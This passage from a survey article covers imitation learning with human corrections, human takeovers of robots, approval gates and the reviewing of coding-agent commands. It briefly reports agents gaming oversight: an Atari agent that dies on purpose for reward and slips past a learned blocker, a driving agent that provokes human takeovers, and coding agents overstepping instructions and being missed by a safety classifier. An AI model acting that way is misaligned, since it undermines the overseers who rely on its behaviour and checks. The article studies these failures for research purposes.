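When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a learner will practically never match the expert exactly, as it can with discrete choices. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the consequences can be worse than quadratic. In systems where small disturbances die away by themselves and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic, a learner whose policy is also smooth and deterministic can have an error in use that is exponentially larger in T than its error on the demonstrations. This happens because the demonstrations may fit two possible systems, and imitating the expert well in one can destabilise the other.

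Simchowitz and colleagues show that the learner can also avoid the problem in their hard example without interaction, by committing to several actions at a time (*action chunking*) or by using a more flexible kind of policy. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states also make simple cloning safe. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops such remedies. Exponential growth is also a worst case, and it did not appear in Foster and colleagues' experiments with a walking figure, even though the figure has continuous actions.

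### Counting labels instead of demonstrations

Foster and colleagues count whole runs in their comparison, so an expert who labels a thousand steps of one run has supplied one unit of data. But neighbouring steps are often nearly identical, and an interactive method does not need labels for all of them. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead. Their version of DAgger runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert to label it and updates the policy immediately.

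Let C be the cost of one such label relative to the cost of one step of an ordinary demonstration. For the same total cost, Li and Zhang's guarantee is better for the interactive method than for cloning when C is well below R/u. Suppose a run can earn a reward of up to 1,000, and recovering from one mistake loses at most 10 of it. R/u is then 100, so an interactive label could cost 20 or 30 times as much as a demonstrated step and still be worthwhile. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is close to R, so the ratio is about 1 and the guarantee does not favor interaction. Like Foster and colleagues, Li and Zhang assume that the learner can represent the expert, so this advantage does not depend on misspecification.

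These comparisons are between guarantees, and the savings in the experiments were smaller. The experiments used four simulated robots on runs of 1,000 steps. The interactive method matched or beat cloning on several of the robots with half as many labels, but its advantage was smaller on the easier ones.

Li and Zhang also show why starting with interaction alone is risky. In one of their examples, the expert walks along the edge of a cliff and occasionally steps down to a safe slope beside it. A wrong move on the edge is fatal, while a wrong move on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never visits. A cloned policy gets stuck in the rest area. An untrained interactive learner keeps falling off the cliff, so it is slow to reach the states where it needs labels. Combining plain demonstrations of the edge with a few questions about the rest area solves the problem with much less expert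 effort than either method alone.

### DAgger for language-model agents

A language model that fixes bugs by searching files, editing code and running tests may take dozens of turns. Its state is the entire history of the task, including its own earlier reasoning. Such a model chooses from discrete tokens, shares parameters across turns and trains with logarithmic loss, all of which favour cloning. DAgger is nevertheless being used again for these models, with larger models as the experts, though the learner may inherit the experts' errors.

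Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, first checked whether the learner's path diverges from the expert's. They converted both models' task histories into numerical vectors and compared them turn by turn. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, grew sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing, even though the learners had already trained on the expert's runs.

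The researchers then let the learner begin each task and had the expert take over at a random turn and finish it. They kept the runs whose code passed the tests, and trained the learner only on the expert's part. A learner with 32 billion parameters, trained on 961 of these runs and 961 ordinary demonstrations, solved 39.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. That was 4.6 percentage points more than with 2,000 ordinary demonstrations. The best mixture reached 40.0%. When the learner also trained on its own opening turns, the figure fell to 31.8%, almost the same as before training, because a run can pass the tests despite a bad start and the learner was copying the bad starts too.

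*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. The learners were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. The expert labelled every turn, whichever model had acted. It also acted in all the turns in the first of five rounds, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three. Each round used 512 tasks.

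They compared DAgger with four alternatives. Cloning used 684 expert runs that had passed the tests. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded the learner according to the test results. In *on-policy distillation*, the learner acts alone and the expert's probabilities serve as a score for each token. In the fourth, the learner started a task and the expert finished it, much as in Lauffer and colleagues' method. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each learner solved, out of the 466 that ran on their system.

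| Training method | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger leads on-policy distillation by 18 tasks for the smaller learner and 17 for the larger. With 466 tasks, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so some of that lead could be luck. DAgger's lead over cloning is larger, but it also had more runs to learn from. When Li and colleagues gave the methods equal amounts of training data and tested the 4B learner on 100 tasks, DAgger reached 26% and cloning peaked at 20%.

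In states the 4B learner had reached, the divergence between its token probabilities and the expert's fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 with cloning, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This is as expected if cloning kept improving the learner in states the expert reaches while making it worse in others.

It is less clear that the classic theory explains the gain. The theory requires the expert's share of turns to average out to zero, but the expert still takes 60% of them in the final rounds. Li and colleagues kept the share high because a weak learner acting alone often fails before it reaches any state worth labelling. Early in training, DAgger solved 20 of the 100 tasks and on-policy distillation solved 13. Misspecification may also play a part, since a 4-billion-parameter model probably can't reproduce everything a 30-billion-parameter model does.

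### When an expert's time is well spent

Interactive demonstrations make the most sense when tasks are long, mistakes are recoverable, and the learner is too simple or observes too little to copy the expert exactly. If the learner is capable and ordinary demonstrations are easy to collect, behavior cloning with logarithmic loss is a sensible default. For continuous control, it should be combined with action chunking or more varied demonstrations.

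Even when interaction is worthwhile, it makes sense to start with ordinary demonstrations, then collect one round of labels on the learner's states before deciding whether to collect more. In Boyalakuntla and colleagues' experiment, the first such round added 30,752 labels to the original 26,373 and raised success from 66.7% to 87.1%. Adding 85,182 labels from the expert's own runs instead raised it only to 78.8%. Interactive labels would therefore have been the better choice even if each had cost almost three times as much as an ordinary one.

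That calculation is harder to make when the experts are human. The experts in all these experiments were programs, except for the person who drove the kart, and programs can label any state instantly and consistently. A person labelling for DAgger has to say where they would have steered while the kart goes somewhere else. Li and Zhang note that labels added after a run can be inconsistent, and that many practical systems have experts correct only parts of a run, often by taking the controls themselves.

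## Human takeovers while a robot is learning

A driver turns the wheel, sees how the car responds and adjusts. People labelling states for DAgger often lack this feedback. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this makes the labels worse. Giving the person partial control doesn't solve the problem, because control switches back and forth at random and the steering seems to lag. People who sense they have lost some control also tend to overcorrect.

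In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the learner drives the car until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the person's driving goes into the training set. The labels still come from situations that the learner's own mistakes produced, as DAgger's theory requires, but the person has full control while giving them.

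Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The person took over by turning a steering wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. On five test layouts, a cloned policy left the road six times and collided once. DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. They caution that this is too little data for firm conclusions. In simulation, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had more control, and they suspect that deteriorating labels were the cause. They also say their method shouldn't be used where people can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

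### What the learner can infer

HG-DAgger trains only on the corrections, but the timing of a takeover also carries information. Spencer and colleagues trained a cost function that penalises the states just before a takeover and favours states where none occurred. The learner is trained to keep this cost low while imitating the corrections. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) extends this work.

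A takeover suggests that the robot recently did something wrong, but it doesn't show which action was wrong. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by scoring as many as ten of the robot's actions before each takeover lower than an action learned from successful human experience, although some of those ten may have been harmless.

Unlike a veto, which only blocks a bad action, a correction shows the robot a better one, though it may still be far from the best. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise simulated robots on three tasks and scored their actions with a value function from a separately trained policy. Corrections scored worse than ordinary demonstrations. Some probably also followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. What a takeover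 teaches also depends on its purpose, since pulling an arm away from danger teaches something different from showing how to finish the task (*Physical AI*, 2026).

If nobody takes over, the usual inference is that the robot was doing well enough for the supervisor to accept. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) summarises the assumption behind Spencer and colleagues' method this way. The absence of a takeover is weak evidence that the action was good, and no evidence if the supervisor was looking elsewhere.

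A robot can also learn to rely on human takeovers. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports that a driving agent that was not penalized for takeovers tended to drive straight at the edge of the road. The training method assigned high value to situations where the human took control, so the agent learned to cause them. Teegavarapu and colleagues had to prevent a similar problem in their method, which gives a reward bonus to human corrections. In a version with a single value estimate, the bonus also raised the estimated value of the mistakes that had triggered the takeovers, and success fell as the bonus grew. They solved this by using a second estimate, without the bonus, to value future states.

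### HIL-SERL

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combine takeovers with reinforcement learning in a system called HIL-SERL. Training proceeds as follows:

1. An operator moves the robot by hand controller to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trains on the camera images to recognise when the task is complete. Its verdict is the reward: positive for success and zero otherwise.
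2. The operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot attempts the task with its current policy. The operator watches and can take over at any step with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller for movement in three dimensions.
4. The software stores the operator's corrections in both the demonstration buffer and a second buffer of training experience. The robot's own actions go only into the second.
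5. A separate process draws half of each training batch from each buffer, updates the policy and periodically sends the new version to the robot.
6. As the robot improves, the operator takes over less often and for shorter periods.

Because the demonstration buffer supplies half of every batch, corrections have much more influence than their share of the robot's experience would give them.

The updates are *off-policy*, meaning that the learner can use actions that its current policy did not choose, including the operator's. The system estimates Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s, and each update moves this estimate towards

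r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the current policy would choose there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards worth less. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher Q. A correction therefore shows the robot a possible route to success, but the robot can abandon it for a better or faster one.

The tasks included fitting memory cards and cables to a computer motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard, passing an object between two arms, and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for the timing belt task, which took 6 hours. Each trained policy then succeeded in all 100 of its test trials.

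For comparison, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger policies with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. Across the ten tasks with matched data, these policies succeeded 54% of the time on average, from 2% on the timing belt to 95% on clipping a cable into place. The paper's average of 49.7% includes two more tasks, where takeovers were impractical and the imitation policies trained on demonstrations alone. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, at 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for HG-DAgger's.

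The two methods used similar human data, but HIL-SERL also had a success classifier and learned from the robot's own attempts. The result shows that a robot can learn much more from the same corrections when it has a reliable test of success. The takeovers were also important on some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the success rate was 48% for inserting a memory card and 0% for the dashboard task, but still 100% for flipping an object in a pan.

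### Measuring a robot that people keep rescuing

Luo, Xu and colleagues also tracked the *intervention rate*, the share of time steps in an episode when the human has control. It fell to zero by the end of training with HIL-SERL but did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger.

A robot's success rate during training is a poor guide to what it can do alone. If a robot would complete 40% of its attempts unaided and its supervisor rescues 90% of the rest, 94% of training attempts will succeed. Luo, Xu and colleagues note that their HG-DAgger training curves probably overstate the policy's true success rate for this reason. *Physical AI* recommends counting any episode with a takeover as assisted, even if the robot finishes it alone.

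A robot's measured success rate can be too high if it includes successes that needed human help, but counting only unassisted successes can make it too low, since a nervous supervisor may interrupt attempts that would have worked. A separate test with nobody intervening avoids both problems.

The intervention rate can be misleading as well. It may fall because the supervisor is tired or has become more tolerant, so a lower rate is a good sign only if failures are not rising. Researchers also calculate the rate in different ways. Suppose a person controls 100 steps of a 200-step episode and none of a 40-step one. Averaging the two episodes' rates gives 25%, while dividing all human steps by all steps gives 42%.

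### Using less human time

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, automate many of the takeovers. Their system estimates a value V for the robot's progress, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion, and computes a risk score

R = (1 − V) Σ γᵢ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

where ΔVᵢ is the change in V at each recent step, ε is the progress expected per step, and the weights γᵢ are smaller for older steps. If ε is 0.02 and the robot has made no progress for ten steps, then with equal weights R is 0.14 at V = 0.3 but only 0.02 at V = 0.9. The system therefore tolerates a pause near the end of a task more than one early on. A learned version of this score triggers the automatic takeover. The system searches a memory of earlier takeovers for a similar failure, picks a promising state that the robot reached later in that episode, and uses a second policy to steer towards it.

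On five real tasks, adding this system to HIL-SERL raised average success from 81% to 88% and cut the human intervention rate from 34.3% to 14.6%. Each method had 100 test episodes in all, so the seven-point gain in success has a standard error of about five points and could be due to chance. The fall in human takeovers is more convincing because it occurred on every task. But the 14.6% doesn't include the human effort that went into the earlier episodes used to build the memory.

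*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSERL, a system that needs no human takeovers. It compares the robot's position with a section of one demonstration, and this section moves forward over time. If the robot strays more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the section, the system moves it there, unless that would mean going backwards. If the robot gets stuck near the target, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. These corrections stop permanently once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten of them.

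AutoSERL reached 50 successes in 50 trials on all six of its tasks, in 8 to 45 minutes. HIL-SERL took 6 to 70 minutes and was faster on only one task. In one plug-insertion run, AutoSERL's trained policy took 54 steps, while the demonstration took 99. However, a person still labelled successes, and the starting positions were fixed in this comparison. Liu and colleagues expect the method to struggle on tasks with many different kinds of failure, because a single demonstration contains too little information about how to recover from them.

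In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) still rely on a human but use shorter corrections. They trained a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand to pull a tissue from a packet and to pick up a soft toy. After three rounds, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with the tissue and 13 of 20 with the toy. When trained on the same number of trajectories, all ordinary demonstrations, it succeeded in 15 and 7. Giving extra weight to the corrections was essential for the toy. Without it, the robot trained with takeovers succeeded in only 4 trials.

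Han and colleagues report that combining demonstrations with corrections took 13 minutes of human labour, compared with 20 for demonstrations alone. A demonstration took about 10 seconds and a correction about 3, so 60 of each would take 13 minutes and 120 demonstrations would take 20. These figures match the reported totals exactly, so the totals appear to leave out the time the operator spent watching for mistakes. With that time included, the saving would be smaller and might disappear.

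### One baseline, very different scores

HIL-SERL has become a standard baseline, but its reported scores range from perfect to zero.

| Who ran HIL-SERL | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | Their own tasks, mostly 1 to 2.5 hours of training | 100% on every task |
| Liu and colleagues | Six tasks, fixed starting positions | 100% on every task |
| Deng and colleagues | Five tasks, randomised object positions | 60–90%, average 81% |
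| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Five tasks, randomised starting positions | 0–16.7% |

Some of these differences come from the design of the tests. Liu and colleagues measured how long HIL-SERL took to reach 100%, so its score had to be 100%. Tasks with the same name can also have different criteria for success. Luo, Xu and colleagues counted a memory card as inserted before it locked into place, which made resetting easier, while Deng and colleagues required it to latch.

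The training budget probably matters too. ReF-HIL reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes, less time than HIL-SERL needed for most of its original tasks, so a baseline that stops at about the same point may not have finished learning. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulated experiments with four human supervisors, HIL-SERL also failed to learn within the budget. The ranking of methods can change as well. HG-DAgger did better than HIL-SERL on all five of Luo, Wang and colleagues' tasks, the reverse of the original result.

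If a paper compares methods using the same robot, demonstrations, success criterion and training budget, the comparison shows which method did better under those conditions and with those operators. Scores from different papers can't show whether ReF-HIL is better than UniIntervene, for example, or whether HIL-SERL is unreliable in general.

### Late, early and inconsistent takeovers

Suppose a robot car drifts off its path and the supervisor takes over just before it hits a tree. As Zhu, Meger and Dudek explain, the car learns to avoid the tree at the last moment, but may not learn to stay on the path. They found that late takeovers were less effective for training overall.

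Delays before a takeover are probably normal. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, people tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while, rather than after a single bad action. Zhu, Meger and Dudek saw supervisors react too slowly or wait to see whether the car would recover. They also expect delays to grow as the policy improves and people trust it more.

Their remedy is to ask supervisors afterwards roughly how much error they tolerated. Suppose a supervisor who tolerates an error of 5 takes over in one stretch of driving, while a supervisor who tolerates only 2 lets another stretch pass. The first stretch must be worse, because its error exceeded 5 and the other's did not exceed 2. If the tolerances were reversed, either stretch could be worse, since the first might have an error of 3 and the second an error of 4. The method trains a cost function only on comparisons with a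 clear answer. In simulation, it reduced crashes without harming task performance.

Taking over too early can also slow learning. AutoSERL offers indirect evidence, since its designers can set exactly when a takeover occurs. On plug insertion, correcting the robot after it had strayed only 0.5 cm gave worse results than waiting until 2 cm, because the robot explored less. Waiting until 4 cm was also worse, because the robot got too little guidance. On a drawer-opening task, performance peaked and then declined when corrections never stopped. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn that repeated long takeovers that finish the task can make the system overestimate the value of its situation and destabilise training.

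People are also inconsistent about when they take over. *GAINS* (2026) notes that they may intervene at different times in similar states because they react slowly or judge the situation differently, so its method learns a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single value. *ROVE* (2026) cites evidence that a mismatch between the operator's hand and the robot's during a handover can make the robot jerk and perform worse afterwards. DexHiL reduces this risk for the arm by recording both positions at takeover and applying only the operator's movements from then on.

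### How many robots one person can watch

The experiments above generally had one operator for each robot, so they don't directly show how many robots one person can supervise, but the intervention rate gives an upper limit. If a robot needs human control for 34.3% of its running time, one person can handle at most 1/0.343, or 2.9, robots. At UniIntervene's 14.6%, the limit is 6.8. *MILE* (2025) reports rates of around 30–40% in a study of ten people, which would imply a limit of about three.

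These limits assume that robots never need help at the same time. If six robots each need help 14.6% of the time, independently of one another, two or more will need it at once about 21% of the time. With three robots, this falls to about 6%. The limits also leave out the time a person spends resetting objects, labelling successes and, before taking over, working out what a robot was doing. Since takeovers are most frequent early in training, a person who could manage three nearly trained robots might be fully occupied by one new one.

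Robots could help decide when a person is needed. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases that decision on how novel and how risky the situation is, within a set limit on human help. The supervisor could then be spared from watching constantly, but the robot would have to recognise its own mistakes. If people must still watch, adding robots divides their attention and is likely to delay takeovers. When a robot can cause damage within a second or two, a person may be able to supervise only one safely, even if it rarely needs intervention.

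## Approving or blocking actions one at a time

An approval gate makes the learner wait until a person allows or blocks each action it proposes, whereas a supervisor who takes over from a robot has to notice the danger in time. Reviewing every action takes many human decisions, so designers often want to replace the person with a classifier once it has enough examples of what to block.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

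Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested the whole arrangement on three Atari games. They wanted a reinforcement learner to master a game without ever taking a catastrophic action, meaning one that the human overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training. Ordinary trial and error can't achieve this, because a learner has to try a bad action, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it. Their scheme works as follows:

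1. The learner proposes action a in state s. The game runs slowly enough for a person to react.
2. If the action is catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty in place of its reward. Any other action goes ahead.
3. Software records s, a and whether the person blocked the action.
4. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker trains to predict the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold to let no catastrophe through, at the cost of blocking some harmless actions.
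5. The game returns to full speed for another 12 to 24 hours of training, with the Blocker in the person's place.

Losing at Atari harms nobody, so the researchers had to define a catastrophe for each game. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The overseers, Saunders and Sastry themselves, could prevent any of these by changing the action at the last moment, so they didn't need to play well.

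With no oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the gate, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Road Runner was harder partly because an agent could raise its score by dying. If it died at the right moment, it got to repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than it could on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames. Retraining on the corrected labels cut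 deaths from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, so a fairly small number of human labeling errors had probably made the Blocker much worse.

### Why penalties were not enough

Saunders and colleagues tried the simpler method of penalising catastrophes heavily and relying on the agent to learn to avoid them. The agents had already been through the human blocking phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. Catastrophes became rare but never stopped.

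In Pong, the cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier while training on new experience. (The name is unrelated to the catastrophes in the games.) Once the agent avoided the bottom of the screen, it stopped receiving the penalty, and later updates gradually erased what it had learned until it tried the forbidden move again. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

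Random exploration could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers left the gate in place and counted how often the agent attempted a catastrophe with and without random exploration, and with and without further learning.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode of Pong | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses actions at random, weighted by its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
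| Agent always takes its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while learning continued, but switching off learning reduced the attempts in both cases. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs a gate that stays in place, however well it has behaved so far.

### How much human time a gate needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N

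where t is the time a person takes over each observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

Supervision took so little time because an untrained agent makes mistakes constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms and can fall off ledges, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching. They concluded that their version of the method wouldn't scale, and suggested having agents seek out catastrophes early in training or calling the person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation.

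The formula also assumes that the person judges the last observation as accurately as the first. At a ρ of 100,000, the person would have to stay alert through 99,999 harmless actions to catch one bad one.

### People who approve a coding agent's commands

Coding agents have made it common for people to approve or block actions one at a time. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and its manual mode asks the user to approve commands one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people judge these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor recorded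 the answer.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed, so 110 commands got past both. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

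The company was testing its own product, and the results supported a change it was about to make. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study. People with no code of their own to lose may care less about a destructive command, so 13.6% could be too low for programmers at work. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start.

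The 89% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The controlled study doesn't give one, but an earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these tools, accepted that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but pointed out that 11% of the planted commands would still have run. He also wanted independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

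These reservations can't easily account for a gap of 75 percentage points. Anthropic's figure for ordinary use, that people approve 97% of permission prompts, is much weaker evidence. If 97% or more of the requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve at least that share.

People have done better in two smaller experiments. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers review an agent's proposed actions in email, documents and purchasing, using one of four interfaces. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Some of the assistant's actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

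| Experiment | Who approved | How common bad requests were | Bad requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 in 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people | 7 in 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |

The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. Some of Yan's bad requests were fairly mild. For example, most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may simply have been glad of the help. But bad requests were much rarer in Anthropic's study than in the other two, and research on other kinds of inspection suggests that rarity matters a great deal.

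### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40% or more. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

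The main cause is that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target, and their ability to tell targets from other things changes little. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, shows why. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should block a command if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous command as from a safe one, where

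β = [P(safe) / P(dangerous)] × [cost of a needless block / cost of a missed danger]

If both mistakes are equally bad, β is 1 when half the commands are dangerous and 99 when 1% are. For a reviewer whose average impressions of safe and dangerous commands are two standard deviations apart, this change cuts the share of dangerous commands blocked from 84% to 10%, even though the reviewer is just as skilled and attentive.

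That would be sensible if the two mistakes were equally harmful. If a missed danger is 99 times as harmful as a needless block, β returns to 1, and the reviewer should be as strict as before. But a needless block interrupts the reviewer's own work straight away, whereas a missed danger may surface weeks later or harm someone else, so a busy programmer could easily end up with the wrong β.

Tiredness probably makes this worse. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the operators of automated factories and aircraft, cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An approver at least has to respond to each prompt, but Bainbridge noted that making operators keep a log didn't keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Careless approval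 after many prompts, usually called "approval fatigue", can still explain only part of Anthropic's result, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, may explain some of the rest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among several reasons why agents are hard to oversee. Others are that the user is also trying to get their own work done, and that the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them.

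Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents, though a survey can't show why.

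Approval prompts sometimes lack the information a reviewer needs to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but its effects depend on code that the prompt doesn't show.

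### Losing the skill to judge

A person who approves actions instead of performing them may gradually get worse at judging them. Bainbridge argued that unused skills decay, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may be a novice again when the automation fails. Failures also tend to be unusual, so handling them takes more skill than normal operation did. The operator also lacks recent context. People who ran plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that.

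Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the job itself. A company installs an automatic system because it makes better decisions than the operator, then gives the operator what she called the "impossible task" of checking those decisions.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper is a position paper, and direct evidence for lost skill is still thin. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues, followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of *unassisted* colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before to 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap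 in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, mentions a prospective trial that found no change in skill. The doctors in Poland were also still doing the examination themselves, which ought to preserve more skill than approving an agent's work.

### Whether approvals become training data

In the Atari experiments, each human decision trained the Blocker and, through the penalty, the agent. In a coding agent, refusing a command at a permission prompt stops the command and may lead the agent to try something else in the same session, but it doesn't by itself change the model's parameters or train a separate blocker.

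A company could still reuse the decisions later. Anthropic built its set of 52 overstepping actions partly from sessions in which employees had refused an action, but it used the set to test its classifier. It also analyses sessions from customers who have opted in to the use of their data for training. Anthropic does not say in either article that it trains Claude on individual approvals and refusals. Some research systems learn from such decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Hedwig, which uses developers' past decisions and feedback to adjust when an agent should consult them, and another that predicts whether a person would grant access to data.

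Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. If approvers perform like Anthropic's testers, about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands will enter the training data labelled as acceptable. Taking a majority vote makes this worse, because if five people each independently block a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, a majority will block it only 2% of the time.

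Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that starts when a tired user approves whatever reads smoothly. If training treats approval as success, the agent learns to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make users even less careful. Nobody has yet measured such a loop in a deployed agent, though Cursor's Composer learned to ask needless questions because asking them helped it avoid bad reactions.

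Anthropic's classifier avoids the problem of bad labels because it is a language model that follows written instructions instead of imitating users. The instructions list what to block, such as irreversible deletions or sending private data elsewhere. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history.

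### Fewer and larger decisions

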